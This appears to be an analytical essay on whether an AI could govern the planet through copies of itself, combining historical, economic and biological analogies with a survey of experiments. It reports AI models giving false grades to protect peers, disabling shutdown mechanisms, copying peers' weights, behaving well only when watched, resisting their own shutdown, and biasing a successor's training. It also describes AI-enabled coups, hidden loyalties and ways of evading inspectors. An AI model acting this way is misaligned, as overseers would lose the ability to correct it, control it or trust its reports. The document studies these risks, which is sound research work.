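Some firms have already moved decisions to the centre. In the 1980s a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that a centre can replace much local judgement, but the work was far more regular than governing a province in a drought. Both firms sold a known range of goods through similar shops, and their tills recorded much of the information the centre needed.

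Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that knowledge can also travel outwards from the centre. The headquarters of a restaurant chain has unwritten expertise in marketing and supply, and AI could give this to an independent restaurant owner, who would then need the headquarters less. Copies of one AI already have the centre's general skills, because they share its weights. The inland copy can forecast demand as well as the centre can and also knows about the road, so the centre's main advantage is its view of other provinces.

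Some economists deny that AI affects the problem. Sinclair Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, which AI collects very well, from knowledge, which people discover only by acting in a particular situation. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines similarly cited Hayek to argue that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty as a central planner (statement in the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by the blogger DBx, 2026). Davidson's distinction is a good objection to a computer that only receives data, but a weaker one to a copy that negotiates with harbour clerks every day and learns from what they do. Even that copy would not know what the clerks want until they had to choose.

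Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a computer planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. In the first ten economies, the planner had an average welfare loss of 0.10, against 0.31 for the basic market and 0.27 for a version with added trading. This result is hard to use because the planner could see how much each industry needed from the others while the market firms couldn't use that information, and because about 41% of sectors in one typical economy had no assigned firm. Fernández Salguero says the experiment does not establish that planning is superior.

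The evidence suggests that AI lets a centre take over decisions that depend on recorded, repetitive facts, of which there are many more now than in 1945. A planetary government would still have to give its local copies some real power to make urgent or unusual decisions.

### Commanders and supporters

Giving away power has often gone badly for rulers. Early Tang emperors in China moved their frontier generals from post to post, but by the 740s the emperor Xuanzong was letting them stay for years. One of them, An Lushan, came to command three northern frontier armies with more than 100,000 soldiers, and filled them with officers who owed him their promotions. In December 755 he marched on the capital. According to Sima Guang's chronicle *Zizhi Tongjian* (1084), he showed his officers a forged edict from the emperor ordering him to come and remove the chief minister.

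An took both of the empire's capitals within about seven months. The war lasted until 763. To end it, the court left several rebel generals in charge of north-eastern provinces, and it never fully recovered control there.

A centre that signed its orders and kept them in a shared ledger could have exposed the forged edict almost at once. The officers' dependence on An is a harder problem. If a regional copy starts all the copies below it, writes their first instructions and passes on every order, they may follow it without knowing that it has turned against the centre. To prevent this, the centre could start the local copies itself and communicate with each one directly. It could also reset regional copies often, which would erase whatever they had picked up. The early emperors rotated their generals for a similar reason, but the generals kept their loyalties when they moved. An was also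 a rival of the chief minister and had a position to lose, and we can't learn from Tang history whether a copy would have any comparable motive.

The same dependence on other people protects the public from rulers. Mises believed that even dictators have to follow public opinion or lose power in a revolution. Caplan (2007) argues in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that Mises seriously overestimated how well the threat of revolution restrains dictators. If Caplan is right, much of the protection has to come from the people a regime needs every day, such as its soldiers and tax collectors.

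Even a dictator today needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all of this work, strikes and civil disobedience might have little effect, and the ruler could even replace the supporters who helped in the coup. The argument assumes AI much more capable than today's, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It is about human rulers, but an AI that governed through its own copies would not need human supporters from the start.

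Human rulers who did this might only exchange one dependence for another. Davidson and colleagues note that coup leaders could unwittingly use AI systems that hide different goals, and would then keep power only until the systems seized it. They also warn that an AI company's leader could have one generation of systems build a secret loyalty into the next, and so on, until systems with that loyalty ran the army. In a government of copies, a loyalty hidden in the shared weights would be present in every office from the first day.

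To preserve the check, they recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A planetary AI could apply the same rule by giving different model lineages the power to refuse its orders. This would protect the population but weaken the obedience that government by copies depends on.

In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), Caplan identifies succession as the weak point of totalitarian regimes, which last only if each new leader believes in the system as firmly as the last. If freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them to keep up, and what they see may weaken their commitment. The Soviet Union loosened its controls after Stalin died in 1953, and China did so after Mao died in 1976. Caplan concludes that the greatest dangers are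 political movement towards a world government and technology that helps solve the succession problem.

An AI that governed the planet would combine both dangers. It would not die of old age, and no freer country would be left to unsettle its officials. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that this position would be hard to reach, because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate competition, resistance and social change. Once an AI was in power, the remaining threats to its rule would come mostly from inside. Each reset is a kind of succession, in which the successor starts from the same saved state. Replacing the model with a better one is closer to the succession Caplan had in mind, because a better model has to be different.

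### Williamson's model of control loss

Even when nobody rebels, instructions can lose some of their meaning as they pass down a hierarchy. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He borrowed an example from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had 18 people redraw a picture one after another, each seeing only the previous version. The first picture was an owl and the last was recognisably a cat.

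In the model, each manager has *s* direct subordinates, and each layer passes on a share *a* of what the layer above intended. With *n* layers below the top, the lowest layer has *sⁿ* workers and receives a share *aⁿ* of the original intent. If every copy directs ten others, the ninth layer has a billion copies.

| Share passed on by each layer | After 3 layers (1,000 copies) | After 6 layers (1 million) | After 9 layers (1 billion) |
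|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 94% | 91% |

Williamson used this loss to explain why firms don't grow without limit. In his model, only the lowest layer does productive work, so adding a layer turns the old workers into managers. With *a* = 0.9, eight layers do as much useful work as 9⁸, or 43 million, perfectly directed copies, and nine layers do as much as 387 million. The ninth layer adds 344 million copies' worth of work, but the centre has to pay for a billion more copies. The layer is worth adding only if a perfectly directed copy produces at least 2.9 times what it costs to run. With *a* = 0.99, the figure is about 1.2. A government that didn't have to make a profit could keep adding layers, but its orders would become steadily less effective.

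A wider hierarchy loses less of the intent because it needs fewer layers. If each copy could direct 1,000 others, three layers would reach a billion copies, and 73% of the intent would survive even at *a* = 0.9. Human managers can't supervise 1,000 people closely. A copy might manage more subordinates than a person can, though *a* would probably fall as each subordinate got less attention.

The model also assumes that every order passes through every layer. But a centre can send the same text directly to a billion copies, and each copy then only has to interpret it. Reports can't skip the layers so easily, because the centre has time to read only summaries of summaries. Reports are therefore likely to lose more information than orders. The centre's orders would be clear, but they might be based on a poor picture of the province.

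Multiplying by the same share at every layer assumes that each layer adds a new loss. Identical copies might not fit that assumption. Suppose they all misread "a third of the grain" as a third of what is left after the town has eaten. The first layer makes the mistake, later layers repeat the wrong order, and nothing more is lost. But if every copy tends to round up, the error grows with each layer instead of cancelling out. Somebody would have to know which pattern the copies follow for *a* to mean the same thing at each layer.

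Williamson's model leaves out checking by the centre, although real firms audit their branches and talk to junior staff. It also treats effort that departs from the centre's intent as wasted, but a disloyal manager may use that effort against the firm. If one of the ten copies just below the top turned against the centre, it would take with it a tenth of the lowest layer, or 100 million copies. In the model, this would be a 10% loss, the same as if every copy had been slightly careless.

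Sinclair Davidson, drawing on Williamson's later work, argues that planning inside a company works only because markets outside it provide prices. A company can compare the cost of making a part with the price of buying one. An AI that replaced every market would have no outside prices for such comparisons, so the success of even a very large, well-run firm is limited evidence that the same methods would work for a planet.

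### How bodies control their cells

Hanson observed that larger groups tend to have less unified aims, but an animal's body is an exception. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, far more than the number of AI copies anyone expects to run soon, and nearly all of them work for the body as a whole. Almost all of them descend from one fertilised egg, so they start with the same inherited information, as copies of an AI do.

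Shared genes give cells a common interest. A skin cell leaves no descendants after the body dies, but the body's children carry many of the same genes, so evolution favours skin cells that help the body reproduce. Shared weights don't automatically give an AI's copies a common interest, as the conflict over the spare server showed.

Cells don't stay identical either. *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (Cagan and colleagues, 2022) found that a cell in the lining of the human colon gains about 47 single-letter DNA changes a year. Most do no harm, but some make a cell divide faster or survive when it should die, and its descendants inherit the change. In *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (1976), Peter Nowell described cancer as natural selection inside the body, in which the descendants of one altered cell gain further mutations and the most successful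 take over.

Mutant cells can outgrow their neighbors without any intent, and a small advantage is enough if it lasts. A lineage that starts as one cell in a million and grows 10% faster per generation than the cells around it will equal them in number after about 145 generations.

The same process could occur in an AI's copies if they passed on changes that affected how many new copies were made. Suppose a ministry allocates more hardware to whichever copies report the best results, and starts new copies from the current state of those copies instead of the tested version. Copies that exaggerate their results will then multiply, even if nobody intended it and no single copy changed much. Regularly resetting copies to the tested version would prevent this, except when copies pass on changes through their notes.

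One of the body's defences against cancer is the immune system, which finds and kills many abnormal cells. Engels and colleagues (2011) found about twice the expected number of cancers in Americans with transplanted organs, who take drugs that suppress the immune system, though some of those cancers come from viruses that the immune system would normally control. A centre could similarly have some copies inspect the others. Immune cells come from the same egg as the cells they inspect, but they have a specialised role. A disloyal copy might also study its inspectors and plan around them, which a cancer cell doesn't do.

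Another defence is programmed cell death, in which a cell destroys itself in an orderly way. A protein called p53 can stop a cell from dividing or make it kill itself when its DNA is badly damaged. In *Social Controls on Cell Survival and Cell Death* (1992), Martin Raff proposed that most animal cells kill themselves unless other cells keep sending them chemical signals to live. This works like a lease on authority that expires unless it is renewed, and it limits cells that end up in the wrong part of the body, where the signals they need may be missing.

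Cancers often break these controls. About half of human cancers have mutations in the gene for p53, which is part of the same DNA that the p53 protein helps to protect. A centre can avoid this weakness by keeping the control outside the copy, for example by having a dam reject expired orders.

### Starting again from a single cell

Most animals also begin each generation from a single cell. The child doesn't inherit mutations that arose in its parents' skin or liver cells, and its own cells start out almost identical. Cheating cells therefore have to arise anew in each body.

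Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues tested how much relatedness between cells matters in *High Relatedness Is Necessary and Sufficient to Maintain Multicellularity in Dictyostelium* (2011). *Dictyostelium* is an amoeba that lives as separate cells until food runs out. The cells then gather into a small body, in which some die to form a stalk and the rest become spores on top. Since cells from different lineages can join the same body, a cheating lineage can become spores while others build the stalk. When the researchers repeatedly mixed unrelated cells, cheats evolved and spread, including some that could no longer form a body by themselves. In a second experiment, they passed lineages through single cells. The results indicated that such mutants arise too rarely to spread when each body starts from one cell.

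Resetting an AI's copies gives them the same kind of fresh start, with two advantages over the biological version. A centre can reset its copies every hour, whereas a human body has to control its cells for decades. A saved file can also restore the copies exactly, while a child normally has dozens of mutations that neither parent had.

But starting from a single cell also exposes inherited flaws to selection. A serious flaw in the egg affects the whole body, which may then die or leave no children, while other families survive. If one AI governed the planet and its saved state were flawed, there would be no other family of AIs to take over.

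The centre also can't reset copies that run on machines it doesn't control. A cancer normally dies with its host, but a few have escaped that limit by spreading to other animals. One tumour that dogs pass on by contact has outlived the dog it came from by thousands of years, because its cells move to a new dog before the old one dies. Such cancers are rare because cells normally struggle to survive in another body. It may be easier for a copy of an AI to run on another machine.

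Living bodies are still evidence that control need not fail as numbers grow. *Cancer Risk Across Mammals* (Vincze and colleagues, 2022), a study of zoo mammals from 191 species, found that the risk of dying from cancer was largely independent of body size. Later studies have found that the risk rises somewhat with size, but far less than the number of cells alone would suggest. Elephants have about 20 copies of the gene for p53, while humans have one from each parent, and this may help explain elephants' low cancer rates. Larger animals could evolve better controls because many animals with worse ones died without descendants. The designers of a planetary government would have to get the controls right without so many failures to learn from.

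### What analogy cannot establish

Comparisons are useful for refuting general claims. Cancer shows that parts with the same origin can still need policing, and trillions of parts can be kept working together, as the cells of an elephant are. But we can't infer from either fact how likely copies of an AI are to stay loyal.

The comparisons also support different conclusions, and choosing between them requires facts about the copies. An Lushan is the better comparison if regional copies seek power and control their subordinates. Cells are better if copies have no selfish goals and changes build up only through inheritance. The value of *a* is also unknown, and with nine layers, a government would mostly fail at 0.9 and mostly work at 0.99. Researchers have to measure these things in AI systems, where they can run the same model many times and change one condition at a time.

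## Experiments on how AI models treat their own copies

Researchers can test whether a model treats its copies differently from strangers by running the same game twice and changing only what they tell the model about its partner. Long and Teplica (2025) did this in *The AI in the Mirror* with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3.

### Playing against oneself

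The researchers used a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The organisers multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. With two players, each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to that player, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10. The two copies in the dispute over the spare server faced the same kind of conflict, except that players in this game can also cooperate partially by contributing only some of their points.

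In some games, Long and Teplica told each model that its partner was another AI agent. In others, they told it that it was playing itself, so GPT-4o was told that it would play GPT-4o. This was false in the two-player games, where GPT-4o played Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 played Qwen3. The researchers also told each model to put the common good first or to maximise its own points, or gave it neither goal. They ran 100 games for each combination.

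When both players were instructed to be selfish, telling the models they were playing against themselves raised their contributions by an average of 2.0 to 3.3 points per round. When both were instructed to serve the common good, it lowered their contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

The increase fits the evidential argument for cooperating with a copy, because a selfish player who expects its partner to match every contribution expects to get back 1.6 points for each point it gives. The decrease is harder to explain. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have been cautious with a partner whose reasoning abilities were like their own, but the models' written reasoning seldom mentioned playing against themselves. The set-up may also have made the models suspicious, because the organisers repeated the rules and the partner's name every round. In one game, Sonnet 4 complained of "the SEVENTH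 reminder".

Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking the models for their reasons. The largest average difference fell from 4.2 points to 1.3, and the pattern among selfish players became unclear (the paper's text and its table disagree about some of them). In each version, only five or six of the nine combinations showed statistically significant differences.

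Finally, four real copies of each model played one another, 50 times per condition. Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 now contributed up to 2.5 and 1.5 points more, respectively, when they had the common-good instruction and were told that the others were copies. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 also gave more, while Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. With four players, each contributed point returns only 0.4 points to the contributor, so these games differed from the earlier ones in more than the partners' identity.

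The experiments used old models playing for worthless points, and the results don't support a general rule about how models treat their copies. They do show that the word "yourself" can change what a model does, and that the direction of the change can depend on the rest of its instructions. A centre therefore could not assume that telling its copies about one another would make them cooperate.

### Recognising a copy

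The two-player games also worked only because a model could not check who its partner was. An outsider who wanted favours from a government's copies could likewise falsely claim to be one of them.

Models may not be good at spotting the lie from what the other player writes. Long and Teplica describe a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models could, to some extent, distinguish their own writing from that of other models and people. Further training strengthened this ability, and models that recognised their own writing better also rated it more highly. But in another 2024 study, Tim Davidson and colleagues had models write answers to security questions and later pick out their own answers from a list. They found no consistent self-recognition, and the models seemed to choose whichever answer they thought best.

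Recognising one's own style also differs from regarding its author as oneself. Hao and Ho told their models that the copy had the same weights, context, goal and preferences, but models without identity training still almost never called it "me". Versions trained to identify with their weights called it "me" in 70% of answers, and versions trained to identify with their preferences did so in 83%. Versions that identified with their running process never did. Whether a model counts a copy as itself therefore seems to depend heavily on its training.

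### When two copies argue

The players in these games could not talk, but Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two instances of the same model opposite starting opinions and let them argue for ten rounds. They tested three small open models on questions about management, money, personality and national attitudes, and on an older set of questions about cooperating with another instance of oneself. For the older set, they told one instance to value its own continued operation and to consider hiding flaws or violations that threatened it, and gave the other instance the opposite instructions. The conversations are evidence of how copies settle a disagreement, but not of how often a model would choose by itself to hide something for a copy, because the researchers assigned that inclination.

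Most conversations between instances of Ministral or Qwen ended in agreement, but most of those between instances of Gemma did not. A simple model with two probabilities fit the overall pattern fairly well, with predictions that were on average about 7 percentage points from the observed rates. In each round, a disagreeing pair comes to agree with probability *b*, and an agreeing pair goes back to disagreeing with probability *a*, so the share of pairs in agreement moves towards *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *b* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.1, for example, the share would settle at 75%, and further discussion would not raise it.

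Simhi and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect agreement from the models' internal activity. After an instance changed its stated answer to match its partner's, its internal activity still differed from that of instances that had agreed all along, and the difference shrank over the next few rounds. This pattern appears only in averages over many conversations. Within a single conversation, the classifier's signal changed direction in more than half the rounds, so it would be a poor way for a centre to check whether a particular copy that says it accepts an order really does.

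### Protecting another agent from shutdown

A government of copies would need some copies to inspect others, and a bad report might get a copy reset. Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on similar tasks in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In a fictional AI company, the model under test had to grade another agent's work or manage the files that held its weights. If the model did its job honestly, the other agent would be shut down, and nobody had asked the model to prevent that.

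All eight models sometimes tried to prevent the other agent's shutdown. They gave false grades, disabled shutdown mechanisms, moved the other agent's weights to safety, or followed the rules only when they expected someone to be watching. The researchers call this peer-preservation.

The experiments also varied the history between the two agents. The model could learn from a company file, its instructions or its stored memory that the other agent had earned a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected cooperative peers most often, in up to 99% of runs, but they also protected some peers they recognised as uncooperative. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported figures from an earlier version of the study with seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's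 weights in up to 97%. These are the highest rates for particular models and tasks, and most combinations had lower rates.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process. A centre could handle such an inspector more easily than one that secretly changes grades, because it would know about the refusal and could reassign the case.

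The history effect is a reason for a centre to choose inspectors that have never worked with the copies they inspect, much as the early Tang emperors moved their generals around. This would probably reduce the problem without ending it, since even a bad history did not remove the protection. These comparisons concern how well two agents had worked together, so they don't show whether a model would do more for its own copy than for an unrelated model with an equally good record.

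Models also resisted their own shutdown more when they had a peer. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when a peer was present and 1% when it was alone. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found a similar effect in a separate experiment on four models. When the model had to decide on its own shutdown, mentioning a peer raised resistance from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. The effect is far from universal, since Yang also found models that complied fully and models that refused on ethical grounds. Still, testing a copy alone may not predict how it will behave among a million others.

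### Repeating the experiment

In *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, independent researchers repeated the main tests on five of the eight models Potter's team had studied. In most scenarios, the models again protected friendlier peers more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged set-up, the results changed too. Google may have altered the model behind its public interface in the meantime. The effect therefore looks fairly reliable in direction but not in size.

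In the replication, the researchers also ran a version that replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, and kept everything else the same. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This is evidence against the models feeling a special solidarity with other AIs. They may simply be reluctant to let a colleague be harmed, and may count shutdown as harm. An inspector with that motive would still give its centre false reports, but the remedy might be different, because one could try teaching it that a reset harms nobody.

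In the Qwen3.5 family, peer-preservation generally declined with model size, though unevenly. More reasoning raised the rate in Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In nearly all the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead, so a misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain its behaviour.

The researchers also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of training. The rates for the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%, so the total changed little. But the rate of moving a peer's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A centre that tested only for the first behaviour would have thought that training had solved most of the problem. Larger models may respond to training differently.

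### Whether the scenarios invite the behaviour

Some critics think the result came largely from how the experimenters built the scenarios, and that models may have recognised the fictional company as a test. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* relays this criticism from the news site Axios, and Yujin Potter's reply: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." The experiments measure what the models did, and the same false grade could come from role-play, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm or a real wish to save the peer.

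Google DeepMind had already found that much of the earlier evidence for self-preservation came from instructions that stressed the importance of reaching the model's goal. Without such language, scheming fell almost to zero. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language. Her team also ran one scenario in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently moved the peer's weights. This makes it less likely that the laboratory software caused the behaviour, although the scenario was still fictional.

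The rate of misbehavior in a staged test could be too low or too high. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it is playing the rogue AI common in stories like the test scenario. The rate also doesn't show how often deployed systems misbehave, because the experimenters chose a situation in which honest work leads to another model's shutdown. If a deployed agent meets that situation once in 10,000 tasks and misbehaves in half of those cases, it misbehaves that way once in 20,000 tasks.

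That calculation is reassuring for an office that uses a few agents to write reports. It is much less reassuring for a government by copies, which would send inspectors into this situation every day. Outside staged tests, agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took unauthorised actions to help their peers, but researchers don't know how often deployed agents had the chance to do so and declined.

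### The test with the only copy

Palisade Research's shutdown tests were simpler and involved no peer. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* describes how each model worked through easy math problems and learned partway through that its computer was about to shut down. After o3 often sabotaged the shutdown in the first runs, Palisade added an instruction to allow it. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged it at least sometimes, including codex-mini, which did so in 47% of runs even when the instruction said to allow the shutdown with tasks unfinished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once they had the instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted at all.

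Schlatter and colleagues (2026) published a fuller version in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, models obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where an operator gives a model standing instructions before any user speaks, and where a centre would naturally put its shutdown rule.

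Researchers at Google DeepMind examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and reached a more ordinary explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* confirmed this with 100 runs of o4-mini. Palisade had also told models that shutdown took priority over all other instructions, but reported that OpenAI's models often resisted anyway. Palisade and DeepMind worded the instruction differently, and the wording apparently matters a great deal.

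Palisade saw stronger resistance to shutdown when models read that they were the only copy and would never run again. A commenter on Palisade's post tried a prompt that described shutdown as the way to score points, then added a line much like the one about never running again. The added line made no appreciable difference. This result is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, and fits a model that is trying to succeed at its task. However, the commenter had adjusted the prompt using two of the tested models, so the result is only suggestive.

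To isolate the effect of a copy, a researcher would have to change only whether a copy remains after the shutdown. Hao and Ho came closer to this. Before any training on identity, their five models accepted shutdown in 47% of answers when an identical copy would take over the work, and in 58% when an unrelated model would. In those models, at least, a surviving copy did not increase acceptance of shutdown.

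### Loyalty to copies and loyalty to the centre

Shulman hoped for minds that would accept deletion for the sake of their group. A centre also needs copies that will report a failing colleague and let it be reset. A copy that would give up its own server for a colleague may also falsify a report to save that colleague. Both acts are loyal to other copies, but the false report keeps the centre from detecting and replacing copies that have gone wrong. If most inspectors did this, the centre would receive good reports from everywhere and could not tell which were true.

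The centre would be better off if its copies did not mind which of them was running. Hao and Ho's training moved models in that direction but also had other effects. The table gives average results for the five models before training and after training to identify with different things.

| What the model identifies with | Accepts shutdown if an identical copy takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated model takes over | Approves an unneeded extra copy of itself | Makes its successor follow the operator |
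|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on identity | 47% | 58% | 15% | 96% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% | 53% | 85% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 42% | 43% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 43% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 45% | 41% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% | 24% | 86% |

For the last column, Hao and Ho told each model that it had developed a more capable successor and would retire once the successor was in use. The model could train the successor as its own continuation, make it obey the old model over the operator, or have it follow the operator. The versions that identified with their goal were the most willing to be replaced by a copy, but they had the successor follow the operator in fewer than half of their answers. They chose continuation in 44% and put themselves above the operator in another 10%.

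The original models look more obedient than the goal version, though an operator who saw only the first column might pick the goal version as the ideal official. The original models almost always handed over the successor and rarely approved pointless copies. They were only moderately willing to be replaced, but a centre can reset a copy without its consent if the copy has no control over the hardware. The centre can't easily do without honest work on the next model.

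The models had no tools and no access to their own weights, and the researchers trained each version only once. A model that approves an extra copy in a questionnaire might never try to make one.

In another scenario, the models prepared training material for a successor. The material was divided equally among six groups of examples, each teaching a different idea of what "I" means. A model could keep the shares equal or raise one group to half of the total. Between 67% and 88% of answers, depending on the version, raised the group that matched the model's own idea of itself. No leader had asked for this preference, unlike the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues warned about. Brief training on the meaning of "I" was enough to produce it. If a centre let its copies help train their replacements, somebody would have to check the training material for this kind of preference, and the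 most convenient checkers would be other copies with the same preference.

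## Experiments on how copies drift apart

After a copy starts work, its behaviour can change because its context fills with new material or because further training alters its weights. At present companies mostly see the first kind of change. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. Between updates, copies of one model can drift apart only through their contexts. But researchers are building agents that keep learning as they work, and a government would have good reason to want them.

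### Holding a goal over a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put each of four models in charge of a fictional investment fund and instructed it to pursue one goal, such as maximising profit. Over 30 rounds of trading, it received news articles and emails that argued for a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but none ordered it to switch. The drift score measures how much the share of the budget invested in stocks serving the assigned goal fell, compared with runs without this pressure. It ranges from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift).

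When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, the four models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. With the goals reversed, scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other removed most of the drift.

In a harder version, the model had to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. Models generally did worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. A governing copy with this weakness might stop issuing permits under a repealed law but leave the old permits in force.

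The length of the run did not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, the models drifted much less. When the researchers instead filled the models' earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were imitating their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

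Newer models drift less from their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran the fund simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, giving it the full history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably recovered within ten rounds.

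A centre that replaced a drifted copy and gave the new one its predecessor's records would recreate much the same conditions as this experiment. The danger depends on the task, though. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to sort patients in a queue, most of them recovered from the bad history.

A model's own history can also make it slow to follow new instructions. Menon and colleagues changed the assigned goal after 15 rounds by rewriting the instructions at the start of the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. A centre would therefore have to check that its copies had adopted a new policy, even if all of them had received it.

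### Drift towards what training taught

Copies can drift in the same direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued that the check was necessary. GPT-5 mini obeyed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it disobeyed in all ten runs. It drifted far less when the instruction required the check and the comments argued for speed.

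Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely drifted on that pair of values. Across the three pairs tested, however, GPT-5 mini and Haiku were more likely to abandon instructions that conflicted with security or privacy than to abandon security or privacy. All copies of one model learned the same values in training, so many of them could abandon an order at once if it conflicts with those values. Their shared weights would make them drift in the same direction, though when each copy gave way would depend on the pressure it faced locally.

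Average scores can also hide rare breakdowns. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it lost track of the business and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to the context filling up. If one run in a thousand failed this way, a government of 10 million copies would have 10,000 such failures.

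### Leaving the trained character

A chatbot's weights can produce many characters, and training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a hive, and recorded the average activity for each. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average when the model answered as itself. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual character.

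Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was programming or writing. They moved well away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In a separate test, models farther from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

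The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Drift therefore looks more like a response to what the copy is currently reading than like slow wear. The inland copy, which reads petitions from desperate farmers, would get more messages that cause drift than the port copy, which reads shipping schedules.

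The researchers also tried to stop the models from drifting. If *h* is the model's internal activity, *v* the axis (with length 1) and *τ* the lowest acceptable position along it, the software leaves *h* unchanged when *h*·*v* is at least *τ*. Otherwise it adds (*τ* − *h*·*v*)*v*, which raises the position to *τ*. This cut harmful answers to prompts designed to change the model's character by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. A centre could install the same limit in every copy, but it would prevent only drift that shows up along this axis.

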